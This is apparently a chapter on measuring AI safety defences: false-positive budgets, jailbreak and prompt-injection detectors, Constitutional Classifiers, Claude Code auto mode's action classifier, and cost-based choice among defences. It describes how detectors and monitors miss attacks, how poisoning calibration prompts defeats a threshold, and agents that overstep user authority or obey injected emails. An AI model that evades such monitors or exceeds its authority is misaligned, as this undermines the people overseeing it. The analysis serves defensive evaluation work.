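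On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 worked alone on 67 of the 262 tasks and solved 28 of them, while 32 of the other 195 succeeded with help from a fallback model. The same runs therefore give a score of about 11% if only the 28 solo successes count, 23% if the assisted successes count too, or 42% if the tasks that involved the fallback model are excluded. The 42% is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 would have done on the full test, because the classifiers selected which tasks it worked on alone.

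Excluding refusals can also reverse a comparison. Tessl, a company that sells a coding agent, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks, and Fable 5 led by 92.9 points to 92.0. Tessl had left out another 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those tasks counted as zero for Fable 5, its average would fall to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead as long as it averaged more than 32 points on them.

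Each rule suits a different purpose. Counting fallback answers shows what people get in Anthropic's apps, and counting refusals as failures shows what a developer gets with the default settings. Excluding refused tasks comes closest to measuring the underlying model's ability, but only for subjects that the classifiers allow. A tester who publishes the number of refusals and the results on refused tasks and on the rest lets readers calculate all three scores.

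Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 later in June and then re-released it with further safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases. On Mercor's general test of agents, the re-released model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before. But on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the records of a running system, its success rate fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, a drop that a developer who ran only the general test would have missed.

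The agent program around the model can matter as much as the choice of test. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks in one biology benchmark when it ran in an agent program called Pi, but 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most of LatchBio's benchmarks, so an evaluator can't apply a fixed correction for the program.

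## False-positive budgets

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more legitimate work. An operator with a false-positive budget first decides how much legitimate work the detector may flag, then measures how many attacks it catches within that limit.

### From alarms per day to a threshold

Four steps lead from a budget to a detection rate:

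1. State how many false alarms the service can bear in a given period.
2. Divide that number by the number of benign items in the period. The result is the budget, α.
3. Score a sample of benign items and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores, which is the score that only a share α of them exceed.
4. Keep the threshold fixed, and measure both the false-positive rate on new benign items and the share of attacks flagged.

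Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, almost all of them benign, and its staff can review 200 false alarms a day. The false-positive budget is then α = 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.02%, so the threshold should be the 99.98th percentile of benign scores.

A sample of 200 benign prompts is too small to set a threshold for a budget of 200 false alarms a day. The strictest threshold the sample supports is its highest score. On average, one new benign prompt in 201 will score higher, causing about 5,000 false alarms a day. The chance of staying within the budget at that threshold is only about 4%. The operator could set a higher threshold, but the sample doesn't show how much higher it needs to be.

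Checking the result takes even more data. If none of 200 new benign prompts triggers an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the 3/n rule, or 15,000 alarms a day. To show that the rate is below 0.02%, the operator would need about 15,000 benign prompts with no alarms. Estimating a rate of 0.02% to within a fifth of its value would take about 500,000 prompts. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.42% for its filter, but this is based on one false alarm in 238 benign prompts. The 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 2.3%, or about 700 to 23,000 alarms a day on this service.

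The service could collect 500,000 prompts in half a day, but someone would have to remove the attacks. If 0.1% of the sample were attacks and the detector gave them the highest scores, they would fill the whole top 0.02%, and a threshold set there would miss the other four-fifths of them.

### ROC curves and AUROC

The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

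Researchers often report the AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. If a detector scores 2% of benign prompts above every attack and the other 98% below every attack, its AUROC is 0.98, but it catches nothing on a false-positive budget of 1%. A second detector scores half of all attacks above every benign prompt and the other half no differently from benign prompts. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches at least half of all attacks on any budget.

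The AUROC does set a minimum. Since the true-positive rate never falls as the threshold is lowered,

detection at α ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α

A detector with an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive budget of 1% is guaranteed to catch at least 80% of the attacks in the test. With a budget of 0.02%, the same AUROC does not guarantee that it will catch any. That would require an AUROC above 0.9998.

Good detection at a fixed false-positive budget may not be enough to show that a defence preserves utility. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on agents that operate a computer. In one test, a threshold with a 1% false-positive target cut the share of outputs that repeated the injected instruction from 100% to 10%. However, the agent completed only 0.5% of its ordinary tasks under the paper's strict scoring, with or without the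 probe, so the test could not show whether the probe did any harm. The paper does not present the result as evidence about deployment.

### A 5% budget on real prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether detectors keep to their budgets on real users' prompts. They studied four detectors that read a model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious, at several layers of the model, and flags unusual patterns.
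- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal activity.
- A linear probe learns to separate benign from malicious activity using MTK's reference prompts.

A windowed perplexity filter served as a baseline. The researchers ran all five on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with twelve families of published jailbreaks, including suffixes, translations into Zulu and persuasive rewordings.

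Each detector's threshold was first set to flag 5% of prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ones, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most of the detectors exceeded that. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because MTK flagged fewer benign prompts when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat.

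The table gives the range across the four models. The detection rates are averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Detector | Benign prompts flagged with the "5%" Dolly threshold | Average AUROC | Detection at 5% | Detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 0.91–0.96 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 0.79–0.95 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
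| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 0.59–0.93 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 0.88–0.95 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 0.52–0.60 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

Setting the threshold on Dolly also made detection look better than it was. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks with that threshold but flagged 23.6% of benign ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught 57.0%. At a false-positive budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. On Llama 2, MTK had a much higher average AUROC than the perplexity filter (0.935 against 0.574), but at the 1% budget it caught fewer attacks (12.5% against 17.1%).

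A small change in the false-positive budget can greatly change how many attacks of one family a detector catches. On Llama 2, MTK detected SAA, an attack that combines a template with a suffix, with an AUROC of 0.942. It caught 11.4% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms on the 500 benign test prompts. The SAA prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, which may explain why their scores are close together. But Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK caught only 11.2% of those at the 5% budget, compared with 93.5% without the suffix.

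Tuning a detector to one attack family can weaken it against others. Replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA itself and reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Performance also depends on which reference prompts are randomly chosen. MTK's published configuration had the highest average AUROC of about 50 random draws on three models and the second highest on the fourth, so a typical draw would do worse.

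The attackers in this study submitted only published jailbreaks, without adapting them to the detector, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker. The models are small and old, and the researchers adapted some detectors to models that the detectors' developers hadn't used, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

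An agent's benign sample should include the material the agent reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that the format of a tool's output can change a detector's false-positive rate, and that the rate on ordinary prose does not predict the rate on tool outputs. It recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs and calculating how many tasks they block.

### When the underlying model changes

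A detector that reads a model's internals can also exceed its false-positive budget after the developer updates the model. Suppose an update raises every score by the same amount. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but more benign prompts score above the old threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how false-positive rates changed across 16 public model updates. They trained probes on the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 tests in the study's first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 tests and fell by more than half in another.

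The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At a million benign requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A later update to the chat model almost eliminated false alarms, but detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in AUROC. An operator pleased to see fewer false alarms might not notice the missed attacks.

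Most updates in the first phase turned a base model into a chat model, which a running service would rarely do. The second phase was closer to ordinary maintenance, although the input format also differed between the phases.

An operator who has kept the benign prompts used to set the threshold can easily correct it by running them through the new model and taking the quantile again. In all nine first-phase tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. The detection rate may still fall, because the new model may separate attacks from benign prompts less well.

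An attacker can then target the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who gets ten high-scoring harmful prompts into the sample can push the threshold above every benign prompt's score. When Shire and Kim simulated this, the repaired detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Even without an attacker, a sample this small gives an imprecise threshold. If nothing else changes, the true false-positive rate can easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.7%.

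### Comparing detectors at the same rate

A comparison of detection rates means little unless the detectors have similar false-positive rates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its defence caught 93.9% of jailbreaks on one model, against 72.0% for the strongest rival. It flagged 1.6% of benign prompts, compared with 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Some of its lead over PromptGuard and Llama Guard 4 may come from a lower threshold for flagging prompts. Comparing detectors at their default thresholds doesn't solve this problem. In tests by *PromptShield* (2025), PromptGuard at its default threshold caught 22.82% of attacks and flagged 2.91% of benign items, a poor result on both measures.

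The remedy is to adjust the thresholds until both detectors have the same false-positive rate on the same benign items. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) did this in *Gate AI* for a detector of prompt injection and jailbreaks, using 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples. They have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Constellation Network, which sells the detector and published the evaluation on the day it announced the product (Constellation Network, *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*, 2026).

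With one threshold for all the benchmarks, Gate AI caught 95.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.0% and 98.9% at 4.2%. A competitor with the second pair of figures would seem to miss only a quarter as many attacks, although it would be the same detector. Goehausen and Sousa therefore reset Gate AI's threshold to match each rival's published false-positive rate where they could. Against Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, Gate AI scored 88.7% to 82.3% on one benchmark at a matched rate of 0.7%. (The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.)

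Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate helps only if an operator would accept that rate. On another benchmark, Gate AI led Lakera Guard by 83.9% to 80.9% at a matched rate of 29.5%, but we can infer almost nothing from this about their performance at 1%. Even at 1%, the service with 200 reviews would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

Several choices in the evaluation favour Gate AI. The researchers picked the matched thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the results. For rivals other than Lakera Guard, they show a matched comparison only when it improves Gate AI's score. They ran no attacks that adapt to the detector.

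False-positive rates can be compared directly only if they are measured on the same benign prompts. Lakera advertises a rate of 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on its own benchmark after tuning for each customer. According to Constellation Network, independent papers report rates of 12.4% and 17.4% for Lakera on two public sets of benign prompts.

### Several filters, one budget

Many services run several filters and block an item if any of them flags it. The filters then share one false-positive budget, because their false alarms add up as they do across an agent's repeated tool calls. Four filters that each flag 0.5% of benign items together flag about 2.0% if their mistakes are independent, and 0.5% if they always flag the same items. The combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates, so an operator can stay within a budget by dividing it among the filters. For example, a budget of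 200 false alarms in a million daily requests allows each of four filters 50, or 0.005% of requests. This limit is stricter than necessary if the filters' mistakes overlap, which the operator can check by running all four on the same benign sample.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) add a monitor to an existing guardrail. The monitor checks a stream of prompts for signs of a new attack method, and the system intervenes if either the monitor or the guardrail raises an alarm. Adding the monitor caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. They capped the monitor's alarm rate before testing it, but the cap applies to streams of known attacks, so it doesn't limit alarms on benign users. After one alarm, the monitor escalates every later prompt in the stream, so a single false alarm could use up many reviews.

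In a *cascade*, a first filter that uses little compute passes anything suspicious to a more thorough second filter, and the system blocks an item only if the second filter also flags it. If the first filter flags 10% of benign items and the second flags 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%. The first filter can therefore be far more sensitive than the budget would otherwise allow. But an attack that either filter misses gets through, so the second filter can lower the detection rate but not raise it.

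### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier reads users' inputs and another reads the model's output as it appears. Either can block the exchange. Both were trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

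Sharma and colleagues also report that attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a guarded model without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. The attackers were testing an earlier version that refused far more often, so the 0.38-point figure does not apply to it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input, then uses cascades to reduce computation. In the final system, a probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passes on.

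| System | Added computing (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

For the first two systems, the researchers set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Both systems refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic, so the WildChat rate was an overestimate here. The rates in the last column include any correct refusals, so false refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic for the final system.

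Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing, down from 23.7%, and an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is much smaller in the table, where the older design, as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues, refused 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that version, the final system reduced refusals by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

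The evidence that the final system protects better than the older design is also weaker than the table suggests. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and 13 in the older design in 695,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

### Claude Code's auto mode

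The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode is also a cascade. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates at each point:

| | Real traffic blocked (10,000 actions) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
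|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. The 17% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%, because Anthropic had only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from Anthropic employees, whose work may not resemble other users'. Some actions, such as reading files, never reach the classifier. If the 10,000 actions include these, the false-positive rate among the actions it reviews is higher.

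A false-positive budget also depends on how much each false alarm disrupts the agent's work. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. It stops for the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic notes that a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session.

Both error rates were much higher on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test with 128 scenarios that varied factors such as how much damage an action could do. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of 142 that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%). The account is second-hand, and another Claude model judged the actions, with human checks. But the results suggest that the 0.4% and 17% rates may not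 hold where the user's permission is unclear.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement reports better detection. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers themselves rejected 13.6%. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, its miss rate on those and similar attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions of every kind. The nearest figure is from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but this counts mistaken and correct blocks together.

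## Choosing an operating point

A stricter threshold in Claude Code's classifier would catch more dangerous actions and block more legitimate ones. Each setting of a defence produces one pair of error rates, called its *operating point*. Operators have to choose among these points, whether they are comparing settings of one defence or different defences. They usually choose by adding the measures together, by limiting one measure and optimising another, or by weighting each kind of mistake by how much harm it does.

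### Adding the measures together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained small agents on their own mistakes. They let an agent propose actions in tasks with injected instructions, had a stronger model explain why the hijacked actions were wrong, and trained the agent on those explanations. To compare defences on AgentDojo, they used a single score:

score = utility under attack + (100 − ASR)

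The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Tasks | Defence | Utility under attack | ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | None | 29.17% | 27.08% | 102.09 |
| Banking | Meta SecAlign | 25.00% | 1.39% | 123.61 |
| Banking | Self-reflection | 36.11% | 5.56% | 130.55 |
| Travel | None | 12.86% | 4.29% | 108.57 |
| Travel | Self-reflection | 7.14% | 0.00% | 107.14 |

The score gives one point of utility the same weight as one point of attack success. On the 144 banking cases, the self-reflection agent ranks above the Meta SecAlign agent because it completed 16 more of the users' tasks, although it also carried out 6 more of the attacker's goals. The ranking would reverse if a successful attack on a bank account were counted as more than 2.7 times as bad as an unfinished task.

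In the travel tasks, the undefended agent outscored an agent that was never hijacked, because the eight extra tasks it completed counted for more than the six attacks that succeeded against it. An agent that did nothing would score 100, almost as much as the undefended banking agent.

The score also leaves out benign utility. Self-reflection training raised the score of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 133.50 to 145.63, but the number of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59 to 50 out of 97.

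These attack success rates come from fixed attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against each Llama agent on a simpler benchmark, the ASR against Meta SecAlign rose above 60%, while the ASR against the self-reflection agent ended below 20%. Self-reflection may therefore be the safer choice for banking after all, although the score does not reflect this.

### Setting a limit

An operator can instead set a limit on one kind of mistake and choose the best setting within it. With a false-positive budget α, for example, the operator picks the setting s with the highest TPR(s), subject to FPR(s) ≤ α. The operator then doesn't have to decide how many false alarms a caught attack is worth.

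Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, applied a similar rule to refusals. They edited a small part of a model's weights so that it would refuse one category of harmful request, and tried the edit at different strengths. Among the strengths that refused fewer than 10% of harmless prompts, they chose the one that produced the most refusals of harmful requests. They allowed up to 15% for health and legal questions, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart.

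An operator should check a limit on new data. In 3 of the 18 combinations of model and topic under the 10% cap, the published refusal rate for harmless prompts exceeded the cap, with a maximum of 12.8%. A limit also excludes settings just above it but doesn't distinguish among those below it. Suppose one setting refuses 90% of harmful requests and 9.9% of harmless ones, while another refuses 89% and 1%. A 10% cap selects the first setting, although almost any operator would prefer the second.

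One defence *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An operator who cares only about those measures can discard the dominated defence without setting a limit or computing a score. The remaining defences form the *Pareto frontier*. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, the edit by Kasliwal and colleagues refused 90.8% of harmful prompts about crime and 2.8% of harmless prompts. An older method, which steers the model's internal activity, refused 90.2% of the harmful prompts and 68.0% of the harmless ones, so the edit dominates it on these two measures.

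Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, looked for a prompt injection defence that combines high utility with a low ASR. They trained a model to write injections, using 100 examples from one benchmark and only the defended system's replies as feedback. This attacker then wrote ten injections for each case in 13 benchmarks, which ranged from short questions to long reports. Every defence protected the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The defences included PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected text, and DataSentinel, a trained detector.

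| Defence | Benign utility | ASR, fixed template | ASR at 1, trained attacker | ASR at 10, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 73% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
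| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

No defence combined high benign utility with a low attack success rate (ASR). Those that kept benign utility above 70% let through at least 82% of single attempts by the trained attacker. DataSentinel had the lowest ASR at ten attempts, but it still failed in 63% of cases and reduced the model's utility by a quarter.

The frontier also depends on the attacker. With the fixed template, PIGuard dominates DataFilter, because the two have the same ASR and PIGuard preserves more utility. With the trained attacker, DataFilter has a much lower ASR, so neither dominates the other. DataFilter dominates DataSentinel if the attacker gets one attempt, but not if it gets ten.

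DataSentinel's averages combine two different results. On four benchmarks with short texts, the model kept at least 98% benign utility, but the ASR at ten attempts was at least 94%. On a task of finding a passage in a long text, the ASR was only 3%, but benign utility fell from 100% to 8%. The detector let nearly everything through in one setting and blocked nearly everything in the other, so no user would experience the operating point that the averages suggest.

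This comparison used one model with 4 billion parameters, and none of the seven defences restricts an agent's actions. It is good evidence against filters and prompt wording, but it doesn't show that every kind of defence must fail this way.

### Pricing the mistakes

Hermon and colleagues derive a rule for a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. Let q be the probability that the passage is an attack. Keeping it costs C_sec if it is an attack, so the expected cost of keeping it is q·C_sec. Dropping it costs C_fid if it is genuine, so the expected cost of dropping it is (1 − q)·C_fid. Dropping the passage is cheaper when q·C_sec > (1 − q)·C_fid, which rearranges to

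q > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose a missing sentence in a translated contract costs €50 to fix, and an obeyed injection costs €5 because a proofreader will spot it. The translator should drop a passage only if it is more than 91% likely to be an attack (50 / 55). For a payments agent, a wrongly dropped passage might cost €1 of the user's time and an obeyed injection €999, so the agent should drop anything more than 0.1% likely to be an attack. If a passage has a 5% chance of being an attack, the translator should keep it and the payments agent should drop it.

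The same argument applies to any passage whose status is uncertain. Whether to keep or drop the passage depends on how harmful it would be to do either wrongly, so no fixed rule is best for every deployment.

Like refusal precision, q depends on the base rate. If one passage in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of genuine passages, q for a flagged passage is only 0.9%. At that value, the payments agent should still drop the passage, but the translator should ignore the flag.

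Hermon and colleagues note that real systems can also ask the user, run the action in a sandbox or send the case to a human reviewer. Suppose the payments agent can ask the user at a cost of €0.50, and the user always answers correctly. Asking is then the cheapest option whenever q is between about 0.05% and 50%, so the agent would drop a passage without asking only if it was more likely than not to be an attack. A cheap check therefore removes most of the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake, provided users don't start approving everything out of habit.

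### Scoring whole sessions

Attackers can try again after a failure, and ordinary users can suffer several false alarms in one conversation. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, therefore score whole sessions. They work for Lakera, which sells defences of this kind. Their security measure is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a success, and their utility measure is the share of ordinary users' sessions that finish without a block. They combine the two in a weighted sum:

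value = (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility

The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much utility matters. This score makes the trade-off explicit, unlike the score in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*.

The attack data come from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. In late 2024, 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The game assigned each player at random to a general chatbot, a chatbot limited to certain topics, or a tool that only summarises text. It then presented a series of levels with different defences.

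Players found the narrower applications harder to beat. With GPT-4, they solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot, 1.37 against the topic chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser. The topic chatbot was harder to beat than the general one on all three models. The study didn't measure how much useful work the restrictions prevented, though it might be very little for a single-purpose tool.

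Pfister and colleagues also tested three defences on the same attacks: a check for forbidden words, a second model that looks for malicious behaviour, and a detailed system prompt. Each caught attacks that others missed. Blocking a prompt if any defence flagged it stopped 87% of attacks but let through only 62% of legitimate prompts. Blocking it only if all three flagged it stopped 14.5% of attacks and let through 99% of legitimate prompts.

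| Rule for blocking | Value at λ = 0.25 | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any defence objects | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| All defences object | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Best of all possible rules | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The stricter of the two simple rules is better until λ reaches about 0.66. But the legitimate prompts behind this figure came from a set of 60 that the researchers wrote to provoke false alarms, such as a request to spell a word backwards. On GPT-4, a combination of the same three defences wrongly blocked 26.3% of such prompts but only 1.9% of ordinary ones. If the 1.9% rate applied throughout, the stricter rule would be better until λ reached about 0.97, so the choice of test prompts can matter as much as the choice of λ.

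Ending a session at the third block would also have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences, because most of those attackers had triggered several blocks before succeeding. This figure overstates the protection against attackers who can open new accounts.

For ordinary users, the cost depends on how often their prompts cause false alarms. If each prompt in a session of L prompts triggers a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the session survives a limit of T blocks with probability

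Σ C(L, k) p^k (1 − p)^(L − k), summed over k from 0 to T − 1

If a session ended at its third block, 99.4% of 20-prompt sessions would stay under the limit at the 1.9% rate, but only 7% would at the 26.3% rate. The rule would hardly affect most people, but it would lock out almost everyone whose normal work involves codes or passwords.

Neither measure shows whether a defence makes answers worse. With the detailed system prompt, GPT-4's replies were typically about 15% shorter than with no defence, even though the system had blocked nothing. The evidence comes from a password game and models that are now old, so the approach is more useful to a developer today than the particular numbers.

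### Is the trade-off inherent?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an agent reads an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true or forged. If the agent sees the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability p in both. The chance that the attack succeeds is then p, the chance that the agent blocks the genuine request is 1 − p, and the two add up to 1. Better training can't reduce that sum. The agent needs further evidence, such as a record of approvals that the sender can't alter.

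This argument is sound, but it applies only to cases that the agent cannot tell apart. Current systems also fail when they have the information they need. In tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the user asked only for a summary, but the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The user's request was enough to show that the agent should not reply, yet Llama 3.3 70B did so in 54.0% of cases, and a version with SecAlign did so in 88.2%. An agent that followed the user's request could have avoided all of these errors without refusing any legitimate work.

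*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. It applies to a *wrapper*, a program that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. Suppose a harm score varies smoothly across prompts, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Suppose also that the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. If a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt that scores exactly τ, the wrapper changes none of the safe prompts, so it can't change that prompt either. The prompt's score stays at τ, so the wrapper has failed to make every prompt safe.

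Under stronger assumptions, some prompts above the threshold also remain unsafe. But the theorem doesn't cover a filter that simply blocks some prompts, because the filter's response changes abruptly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude further training, checks on the model's output and human review. The result therefore has little bearing on most of the defences that operators choose between.

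Two results suggest that better training can ease the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues restored most of a SecAlign model's fidelity through further training, without reducing its security. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Llama 3.1 8B improved on both measures across all of AgentDojo: ASR fell from 7.59% to 1.26% and benign utility rose from 27.84% to 37.11%. The second result is weaker than it looks because the training data consisted of expert demonstrations of tool use, which may have made a poor agent more competent regardless of the defence. Qwen3-8B, which was a better agent to begin with, lost utility from the same training.

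System rules can help when they suit the task. Progent stopped most attacks on banking tasks with no measured loss of utility, but it halved the number of office tasks completed. Operators can also apply a defence selectively. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) points out that a developer can add the protective tokens only in applications that need them, so other applications lose no utility.

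I think the trade-off is unavoidable for truly ambiguous cases, but most of the losses measured so far are larger than that ambiguity makes necessary. An operator still has to choose among existing defences. A better defence would change the options, but the operator would still have to judge how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Three defences, two deployments

The following example uses invented numbers. Two companies each handle 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 contain an attack. One runs a tool that summarises product reviews, where a successful attack costs €50 in refunds. The other runs an agent that pays invoices, where a successful attack costs €5,000. In both companies, a legitimate task that fails because of the defence costs €5 of staff time. The monthly cost is

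1,000 × ASR × cost of an attack + 99,000 × share of tasks lost × €5

For simplicity, this ignores any useful work lost on attacked requests.

| Defence | ASR | Legitimate tasks lost | Monthly cost, review tool | Monthly cost, invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | €20,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 20% | 1% | €14,950 | €1,004,950 |
| Filter | 8% | 5% | €28,750 | €424,750 |
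| Strict rules on actions | 1% | 30% | €149,000 | €198,500 |

The review tool should use markers, because strict rules would cost ten times as much. The invoice agent should use strict rules, because markers would cost five times as much there.

Both of the simpler methods select the filter, although it is not the cheapest option for either company. One method adds the percentage of tasks kept to 100 − ASR, which gives 187 for the filter, 179 for markers and 169 for strict rules. The other takes the defences that lose no more than 5% of tasks and selects the one with the lowest ASR, which is again the filter. The filter would be the cheapest option if a successful attack cost between about €165 and €1,770.

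The choice depends just as much on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the invoice agent's 100,000 requests contained an attack, its costs would be almost the same as the review tool's, and markers would be the cheapest defence for both.

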